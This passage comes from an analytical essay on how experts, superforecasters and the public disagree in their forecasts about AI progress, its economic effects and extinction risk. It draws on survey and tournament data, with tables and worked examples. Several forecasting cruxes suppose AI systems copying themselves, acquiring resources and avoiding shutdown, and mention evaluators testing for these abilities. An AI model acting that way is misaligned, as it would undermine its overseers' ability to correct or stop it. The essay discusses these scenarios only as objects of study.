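A group can stay below the ceiling and still give ranges that are too narrow. If every expert had forecast that robotaxis would provide 10% of trips, give or take 5 points, their disagreement would have been zero, but they would all have been badly overconfident if the true share turned out to be 60%.

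## Do better-informed groups disagree more among themselves?

Whether experts disagree more than other people can depend on the scale used to measure disagreement, as it does on the robotaxi question. The table gives the middle half of each group's central forecasts for 2030 in Murphy and colleagues' survey. These ranges show how much people's forecasts differ from one another, whereas the ranges in the previous section showed what one typical person thinks possible.

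| Group | 25th percentile of central forecasts | 75th percentile of central forecasts | Width in points | Ratio of upper end to lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10% | 40% | 30 | 4.0 |
| Superforecasters | 3% | 25% | 22 | 8.3 |
| Public | 5% | 29% | 24 | 5.8 |

Experts disagree the most in percentage points but the least as a ratio. The middle half of their forecasts for robotaxis' share of trips runs from 10% to 40%. Reaching 10% from the starting share of 0.27% takes about 5.2 doublings, and reaching 40% takes about 7.2, a difference of two doublings. For superforecasters, the difference is about three. Experts are therefore closer together on how fast the share will grow, but they expect more growth, and later doublings add more points. Going from 3% to 6% adds 3 points, while going from 20% to 40% adds 20.

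Experts also disagree widely on other LEAP questions. A quarter of them think AI-discovered drugs will make up less than 10% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter think the share will be more than half. In the same 2025 surveys, a quarter of experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. The odds at 81% are about ten times the odds at 30%.

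Differences between professions explain little of this disagreement. When Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance would produce about 5% at the usual threshold. The gap between experts and the public is also modest. On questions with a clear link to AI progress, a randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only 16% more often than chance.

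### Disagreement about the economy

The economic survey by Karger and colleagues allows a comparison on more questions. Applying the previous section's calculation to the share of variance between forecasters gives an approximate standard deviation of each group's central forecasts. "Experts" again combines the economists with the AI industry and policy professionals.

| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
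|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 (points) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| GDP growth, 2050 (points) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Labour force participation, 2030 (points) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Labour force participation, 2050 (points) | 4.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Unemployment, 2030 (points) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Unemployment, 2050 (points) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2030 (points) | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
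| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2050 (points) | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Median household income, 2030 | $3,100 | $2,900 | $3,500 |
| Median household income, 2050 | $10,100 | $8,200 | $11,000 |

Experts disagree among themselves more than the public does on three of the ten forecasts, less on five and about equally on two. So experts don't generally disagree more, at least about the economy. Superforecasters disagree least on nine of the ten, perhaps because they all tend to start from historical averages. As before, the calculation leaves out people whose forecasts didn't fit together, which excludes more of the public than of the experts. If those people also gave erratic central forecasts, the public disagrees more than the table shows.

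The kind of expertise seems to matter more than the amount. The standard deviation of forecasts for labour force participation in 2050 is about 4.3 points among economists and 5.4 among AI professionals. AI professionals also disagree more among themselves than economists do about growth, unemployment and household income in 2050, while disagreement about wealth is about the same in both groups.

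The difference is larger in the scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. In February 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast annual economic growth under this scenario for the five years leading to 2050.

| Group | Number of people | Middle half of central forecasts | Width in points | Ratio of upper end to lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 54 | 3.1–5.6% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| AI industry and policy experts | 126 | 3.7–11.1% | 7.4 | 3.0 |
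| Computer scientists | 51 | 3.8–10.0% | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Superforecasters | 54 | 2.5–5.1% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Public | 706 | 3.5–7.8% | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The ranking is nearly the same on both scales. Economists disagree less than the public, and people who work on AI disagree more. Karger and colleagues' own sample shows the same pattern: the middle half of answers ran from 3.0% to 4.5% among economists and from 3.1% to 10.0% among AI professionals.

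Economists may agree with one another partly because they share a set of precedents. In their written explanations, many cited electrification, cars and personal computers, all of which took decades to affect productivity measurably. Someone who reasons from those cases will probably arrive at a modest estimate. AI professionals may know the same history, but some think a machine that can do most human work has no useful precedent. The economists' agreement would then reflect a shared method, and they would all be wrong if that method fails for AI.

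### Disagreement about extinction

Forecasts of extinction differ far more than forecasts of growth. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the tournament's domain experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

The AI experts disagree much more than the superforecasters in percentage points. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%, so half of them were within 0.38 points of each other. In the tournament's public data, 27 of the 29 AI experts gave estimates spread fairly evenly, on a log scale, between about 0.1% and near certainty. The other two gave far lower estimates.

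On a log scale, the two groups disagree about equally. Many superforecasters gave estimates close to zero, but these differ from one another by huge factors. The highest superforecaster estimate is about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, though this ratio depends on just two people and so is a poor measure of disagreement across the group. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is less sensitive to extreme answers. Among all tournament participants who gave an estimate above zero, that range was about 0.0001% to 37% for extinction caused by AI, a ratio of roughly 390,000. For extinction caused by nuclear war, it was about 0.0007% to 4%, a ratio of roughly 5,600.

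Answers of exactly zero complicate these comparisons because zero can't be placed on a log scale. Seven participants gave that answer for AI, and six of them were superforecasters. Leaving them out makes superforecasters look more united than they are. Replacing each zero with a tiny number makes them look more divided than they are, by an amount that depends on the number chosen. If the other 82 superforecasters had all said 0.38%, counting the six zeros as one in a billion would give the group a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and counting them as one in a quadrillion would give it 3.2. The interquartile range avoids this problem because the six are far fewer than a quarter of the group, so the 25th percentile is the same whichever tiny number replaces the zeros.

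### The specialists who agree most

The XPT also included 15 people with expertise in existential risk generally, rather than in one threat. They agreed with each other more than any other group did. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 mostly fell within one or two orders of magnitude, with almost no outliers. Studying the subject may have brought their estimates closer together, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

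Disagreement is hard to measure precisely in a small sample. If people's answers follow a bell curve on a log scale, the interquartile range of 15 people's answers typically differs from the population's by about 30%, compared with about 12% for 88 people. A group of 15 could therefore easily look much more united than the population it came from.

Selection could also produce the clustering, because people who think the risk is one in a million seldom make a career of studying it.

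The log scale also understates disagreement among people with high estimates. Suppose two specialists put the probability of extinction at 5% and 95%, and two sceptics put it at 0.01% and 0.19%. In both pairs, the higher probability is 19 times the lower. But the specialists' odds differ by a factor of 361, because one thinks extinction is 19 times as likely as survival and the other thinks the reverse. The sceptics' odds differ by a factor of about 19. Converting all the forecasts to odds before comparing the groups would remove this distortion.

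A better test is to compare the same people's forecasts of different threats. If expertise produces agreement, specialists should disagree less about their own threat than about others. Some threats are harder for everyone to forecast, so the superforecasters can serve as a baseline. They disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war. The AI experts disagreed about AI roughly as much as the superforecasters did, but more than the superforecasters did about nuclear war, so relative to the baseline they were more united on their own subject. The 14 nuclear experts disagreed slightly more about nuclear war than about AI, the opposite of the superforecasters' pattern. The results for the two groups of specialists therefore conflict, and both groups are too small to settle the question.

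### Why the ratios are wider for 2030

The XPT forecasts of extinction are closer together for 2030 than for 2100 in percentage points, because nearly everyone thinks extinction by 2030 is very unlikely, but they are further apart as ratios. The AI experts' estimates for 2030 span about ten orders of magnitude. Even the 15 existential-risk specialists, who were close together on 2100, were deeply divided about 2030. The ratio between groups is also larger for nearer dates. The AI experts' median is about 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 36 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%).

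Disagreement about when dangerous AI will arrive could explain this. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that AI capable of causing extinction will exist by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2100. Ben puts these chances at 0.01% and 60%. If such AI exists by either date, Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that it will have caused extinction by then, and Ben thinks the chance is 1%.

| Date | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate | Gap in points | Ratio |
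|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.5% | 0.0001% | about 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 2100 | 9% | 0.6% | 8.4 | 15 |

Both think the technology will probably exist by 2100, so most of the ratio between their estimates for that year comes from their views of how dangerous it is. For 2030, their disagreement about timing multiplies that ratio. Very small probabilities are also hard to judge, and someone who writes 0.0001% might have written 0.001% on another day. That noise would widen the ratios for 2030 even if people's opinions differed no more than they do for 2100.

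The public's answers don't show this widening. Their spread on a log scale is similar at every date, possibly because many respondents pay little attention to the date. So a comparison between experts and the public can also change with the year researchers ask about.

### People who have read the same arguments

If experts disagree because they have different evidence, those with similar evidence should disagree less. AI safety researchers have fairly similar evidence, since many read the same papers and attend the same workshops.

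Better-informed groups still disagree a great deal. At a summit for people who work on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction by 2100. Their answers spanned at least two orders of magnitude, so at least one was 1% or lower. In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, the median estimate was 30% for the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Those answers also varied widely.

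People who worry about AI are more likely to choose this work, which probably explains much of why these medians are high. This selection should also have kept most sceptics out of both surveys, so the remaining disagreement is among people who share that worry and have read similar material.

The author and a reviewer of the same report can be even further apart. In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and put the probability at about 5%. David Thorstad, another philosopher, reviewed the report and put it at 0.00002%, which is 250,000 times lower. This pair is extreme, so it can't show how much readers typically disagree. But Thorstad's figure would not have been in the lowest tenth of superforecasters' answers in the XPT, so he isn't the only person to give such a low probability.

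Shared reading also doesn't guarantee that people know each other's conclusions, which Aumann's theorem requires. In the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that people with strong concerns about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range. These forecasters also overestimated how much long-range AI risk others would forecast. Some may have seen less need to explain their views because they thought others already shared them.

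### Do they disagree about progress or about its effects?

Two experts could give different risk estimates because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, or because they disagree about what very capable AI would do. LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, helps separate these two causes by collecting forecasts under slow and rapid progress.

As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports, the survey counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities of such a catastrophe caused by AI:

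| Date | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

If all experts accepted these figures and disagreed only about how likely each scenario is, their estimates of the risk by 2100 would range from 2%, for someone certain of slow progress, to 10%, for someone certain of rapid progress. Disagreement about pace could then separate them by a factor of at most 5. Estimates from most of the AI experts in the XPT spanned a factor of nearly 1,000. That tournament asked about extinction, a narrower outcome, but the difference is large enough to suggest that pace isn't the main cause of the disagreement. The ratio between the rapid-progress and slow-progress figures is larger for 2030 than for later dates, as it should be if timing matters most for near dates.

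Superforecasters' answers in the XPT support this. When they assumed that AI able to match humans broadly or transform the economy would arrive by 2070, their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled. Four times their original 0.38% is about 1.5%, half of the 3% median that experts gave without that assumption.

These calculations use group medians, and individuals may differ. If someone thinks slow progress is almost harmless and rapid progress is almost certainly fatal, their risk estimate would depend heavily on how fast they expect progress to be.

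The experts' written explanations in the 2026 survey suggest other reasons they disagree. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. But only some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. They also disagreed about how to classify future disasters. Some thought AI would soon be involved in nearly every possible catastrophe, while others saw large risks that had little to do with it.

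Experts and superforecasters agree more about less severe harms than about extinction. Respondents to the survey estimated the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts here, whereas in the XPT their estimate of the chance of extinction was about an eighth of the AI experts'. Much of the dispute between these two groups may therefore be about how severe a disaster would become.

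Karger and colleagues' economic survey tests more formally whether people disagree about the pace of AI progress or about its economic effects. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. To check this, the researchers asked people for the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, for their economic forecasts overall, and for their forecasts if progress is rapid. From these answers, they calculated each person's implied forecast if progress is slower, then split the total variance into four parts. Two parts measure disagreement, one from people making different forecasts for the same scenario and the other from people giving the scenarios different probabilities.

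| Group | GDP growth, 2050: effects | GDP growth, 2050: pace | Labour force participation, 2050: effects | Labour force participation, 2050: pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 19.4% | 0.3% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| AI professionals | 31.1% | 0.4% | 61.7% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters | 18.2% | 0.3% | 25.4% | 0.2% |
| Public | 29.2% | 0.3% | 40.9% | 0.2% |

The percentages are shares of each group's total variance, and nearly all the rest is people's own uncertainty. In every group, people disagree far more about the effects of AI than about its pace. The same is true for unemployment, household income and wealth, and for 2030 as well as 2050. Disagreement about pace never accounts for more than 0.8% of total variance.

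Economists disagree about the pace of AI progress. A quarter gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But this disagreement adds little to the variance of their economic forecasts, because they expect rapid progress to change the economy only moderately. Its contribution equals the variance of their probabilities multiplied by the square of the gap between the average outcomes in the two scenarios. For forecasts of growth in 2030, the gap is roughly one percentage point, so two economists who give rapid progress a 10% and a 30% chance would differ by only about 0.2 points of growth because of their views on pace.

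The result would change if people expected rapid progress to have a larger effect on growth. If growth were 20% a year with rapid progress and 2.5% without it, the same two economists would differ by 3.5 percentage points. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters, who expect growth of 8% and 6% under rapid progress and 2% and 2.4% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other gives it 10%. In this example, the pace of progress accounts for 11% of the total variance and its effects for about 3%.

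The researchers acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views about AI progress. Most of the people they surveyed expect even very capable AI to produce growth within the historical range. So Cunningham could still be right about the wider public debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth.

The method may also count some disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects. The rapid scenario combines progress in research, software, creative work and robotics, so two people can picture different machines when they read it. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because people who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics. The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two people who agree about AI in that year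 may still disagree about how much it will improve over the next two decades, and the method counts this as disagreement about economics. The 2030 forecasts largely avoid this problem, and there too disagreement about effects matters much more than disagreement about pace.

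## Do study and argument bring forecasts together?

Comparing experts with other people can't show how learning affects forecasts, because the experts may have held different views before they became experts. Questioning the same people before and after they encounter the arguments gives better evidence. In studies that did this, people who already knew the arguments about AI risk mostly kept their views after months of debate, while newcomers changed theirs after an hour.

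### Four months of paid debate

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during the XPT, even among the most active participants and despite bonuses for persuading others. By the end, the median AI expert still saw a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a chance of about 2%.

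Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence. They think it makes more sense if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, which is easier when nobody will soon prove them wrong. That would explain why the people most worried about AI were extreme only in their long-range forecasts. But careful reasoners with different starting assumptions could produce the same pattern, because evidence about 2100 is weak and their assumptions would matter more for that date. Bayesians who interpret evidence differently can also disagree indefinitely.

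Critics offered the simpler explanation that participants had never properly engaged with the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them were new to the case for AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough time to absorb it. In the comments under the announcement, one participant said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex topics. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

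### Eleven against eleven

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second project in April and May 2023, partly to test these criticisms. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

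The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

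Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
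| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Range | 4%–65% | 2.4%–55% | 0.0000001%–3% | 0.0001%–2% |

The gap between the concerned and sceptical groups' medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Almost all of the change in percentage points came from the concerned group, although its members had spent far less time on the project. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell, moving further from the concerned group's starting position.

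Whether disagreement narrowed within the concerned group depends on how it is measured. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrank from 61 points to about 53, but the ratio between them grew from 16 to 23. Among the sceptics, both the gap and the ratio shrank. The ratio fell from 30 million to 20,000, mainly because nobody still gave an estimate as low as one in a billion.

Argument probably caused only part of this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously, just after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take control without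 causing a catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

The project had no comparison group that made forecasts in April and again in May without debate. Such a group would have shown how much people changed their forecasts because of the news and how much the forecasts changed by chance, since people selected for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the next time. The design may also have worked against convergence, because people chosen for their ability to defend a position are probably harder to persuade than most.

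### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first, suggested by critics, was that the two sides hadn't understood each other. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and both groups correctly reported views held by the other: that killing everyone would be very hard and theories without real-world examples deserved distrust, in the sceptics' case, and that progress was rapid, a technical problem was unsolved and companies had reasons to be careless, in the concerned group's.

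The match wasn't perfect. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. The omission could be important if each side thinks the other's outcome requires a long chain of unlikely events.

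Still, most participants were satisfied with the other group, and the summaries are moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. In the podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said there was no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the subject instead of 50 to 100. Nobody spent that long, so there is no direct evidence either way.

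### How much one event could change

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should come to agree as the results arrive. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone spent ten minutes forecasting each of the best 33, and about an hour on each of the four most promising.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, because the two probabilities of catastrophe, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to the participant's current estimate.

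Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If this happens, their estimate will rise to 28%, so it must fall to about 15.7% if it doesn't. The variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), is 0.16 now and will be about 0.157 on average once they know the answer. Learning the answer would therefore remove only about 2% of their uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues measure uncertainty on a log scale, which gives almost the same result here. A crux this informative would have ranked among the concerned group's best.

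An alarming event can have little expected effect on forecasts if people think it is very unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed people in two separate incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first, but the sceptics put the chance of this at only about 0.2%. Cruxes chosen for each participant would reduce uncertainty more. The best available question would remove 9.5% of the median sceptic's uncertainty and 5.3% of the median concerned participant's.

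A crux that informs one person doesn't necessarily bring two people's forecasts closer together. The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

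| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate of the risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate of the risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Calculating the expected gap requires a single probability for the crux, so Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. The researchers report a slightly larger reduction, 5.35% of the disagreement, because they calculate it on a log scale.

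The effect is small partly because Bayesians can't expect evidence to move their estimates in a particular direction. If the dangerous abilities have a 31.5% chance of appearing, as Yael thinks, Yael's estimate will average 22.9% after the tests, the same as now, and the expected gap will stay at 22.7 points. If the chance is 15%, as Blake thinks, the expected gap will shrink to about 20.9 points. So this crux should bring them closer in points only if the dangerous abilities are less likely to appear than Yael thinks.

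A crux could narrow a disagreement much more if two people agreed about what it meant. For example, both might think that a catastrophe is very likely if economic growth becomes explosive by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but disagree about whether the growth will happen. Their disagreement would be nearly over by 2030. Blake and Yael's estimates, however, stay far apart whatever the testers find.

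The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Either answer would generally move both groups in the same direction, with nearly everyone more worried if the abilities were found and people less worried if they weren't. Both groups thought the abilities probably wouldn't appear by 2030, so most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group gradually becoming less worried. The median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to about 23%.

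Other results would probably push people apart. One question was whether at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant, thought this 20% likely. Riley's own estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if it happened and rise to about 34% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic, thought it 1% likely and would stay at one in a billion either way. If Claire is right that the researchers are very unlikely to do this, Riley will probably end up more worried and further from Claire.

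That question was also the most informative one for the concerned group. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Each side would therefore learn most from its own peers changing their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast at all if the safety researchers changed theirs. In Aumann's theorem, another person's opinion serves as a summary of what they know, but these participants seem to have believed that only some people's opinions were good summaries.

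Several cruxes together might narrow the gap more than any single one. If ten unrelated cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, they would close about 40% of the original gap. But the events are related, since an AI that can copy itself can probably also write software unaided, so later results would narrow the gap less. Participants didn't say how they would respond to combinations of events, and someone may yet think of a better crux.

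### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on the distant future, which supports the third explanation, that they have different long-term expectations. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Sceptics gave a median 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

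The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics thought their own estimates for this century were worryingly high.

The thousand-year question covered both a longer period and a wider set of disasters. Widening the set of disasters alone doesn't seem to be enough to bring the forecasts together. When participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were still 1% and 32%.

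A survey after the XPT gives a better idea of the effect of a longer period. Participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the economy as much, would arrive by 2070, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 1.8 | 8.9 |
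| Extinction by 2100, if such AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if such AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 4 | 2.3 |

The first row comes from the tournament and the others from the survey, which defined extinction slightly differently. Extending the forecast by a century cut the ratio between the groups' estimates by more than half, mainly because superforecasters tripled theirs, but the gap in percentage points barely changed. These results fit the idea that many sceptics expect the danger later rather than never, although nobody can check forecasts for 2200 or the next thousand years.

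The fourth explanation was that the groups' worldviews differ on more than AI. Sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. It also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

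Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this difference. One suggested that it had little to do with temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned group's case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. Researchers could test whether the difference is general by asking the same people how much they trust long arguments on subjects unrelated to AI.

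### An hour with one side's advocate

People who know less about the subject change their estimates much more readily. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. The table shows the changes in estimates that Kestin and Soares found among the 89 people who answered both surveys, excluding one who had known nothing about the arguments.

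| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience's median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, but the event moved the four groups' estimates apart. If the groups had started with the same estimate, the newcomers would have finished about 16 points above the self-described experts.

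People also became more confident. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 points, among those who had known only a little. This resembles the pattern among beginners diagnosing zombie diseases, who became surer much faster than they became more accurate. The survey had no questions about ranges, so we can't tell whether people also thought fewer outcomes were possible.

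The experts' result is weak evidence, because it depends on two people out of ten. The survey could also have missed small changes, since people chose from seven bands, some of them 20 points wide. And attendees rated their prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of unfamiliar arguments might have led some to rate it lower than they would have beforehand.

A larger problem is that an advocate for one side led the event and co-wrote the study. Kestin raised some opposing arguments in questions, but no sceptic had equal time. A talk by a persuasive sceptic might have lowered the newcomers' estimates just as much. The results show that newcomers' estimates are easy to change, but not which way they would move after balanced study. How easily they change may also depend on the setting, since Field's short readings had no significant effect.

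### Nine months of news

LEAP's panelists don't debate each other, so changes in their forecasts mostly reflect what they see, read and use between surveys. In summer 2025, they predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panel answered the same question again in April and May 2026.

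The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times and reports how the public's answers changed.

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

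The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, because the superforecasters changed their forecasts more than the experts did. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. If AI progress caused these changes, it brought together the two groups that probably follow the subject closely and left the public further from the experts.

Experts may also have come to agree more with each other. The share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. But 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Either participants interpreted the same nine months differently, or many of their answers were too rough for them to give the same one twice. The institute hasn't reported whether the overall spread of forecasts narrowed.

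Experts and superforecasters also gave similar dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. The median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these dates only for the 2026 survey, so they don't show whether the two groups have moved closer together over time. Superforecasters' median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

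This looks very different from the XPT, in which superforecasters were much more sceptical about AI than experts were. But LEAP's questions were about how important AI would be, while the XPT debate was largely about whether it would kill everyone. LEAP's experts also include many economists and policy specialists, who may have had less far to move. The comparison therefore doesn't show that nine months of news brought forecasts together more effectively than four months of debate. A fair test would randomly assign forecasters either to debate or to follow the news, and ask both groups the same questions before and after.

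Even striking events don't bring all forecasts together. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it had advanced in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil had seen the same mathematical results, though the gap between the dates is partly due to the forecasts covering different milestones.

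Participants in the 2023 collaboration had considered a similar possibility, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. A result that leads someone to expect AI progress years sooner may therefore barely change their estimate of the danger.

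## Were the experts' ranges wide enough?

Suppose a forecaster says robotaxis will provide between 8% and 35% of trips. The width of that range is justified only if outcomes fall inside such ranges about as often as the forecaster claims. Statisticians call the proportion of outcomes that fall inside the ranges *coverage*. Ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile should have a coverage of half, with the other outcomes split evenly above and below.

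Low coverage has more than one possible cause, and the direction of the misses helps to tell them apart. These are invented but typical results for 40 unrelated questions:

| Forecaster | Outcomes below the range | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Ranges much too narrow | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Right width, but central forecasts too low | 2 | 13 | 25 |

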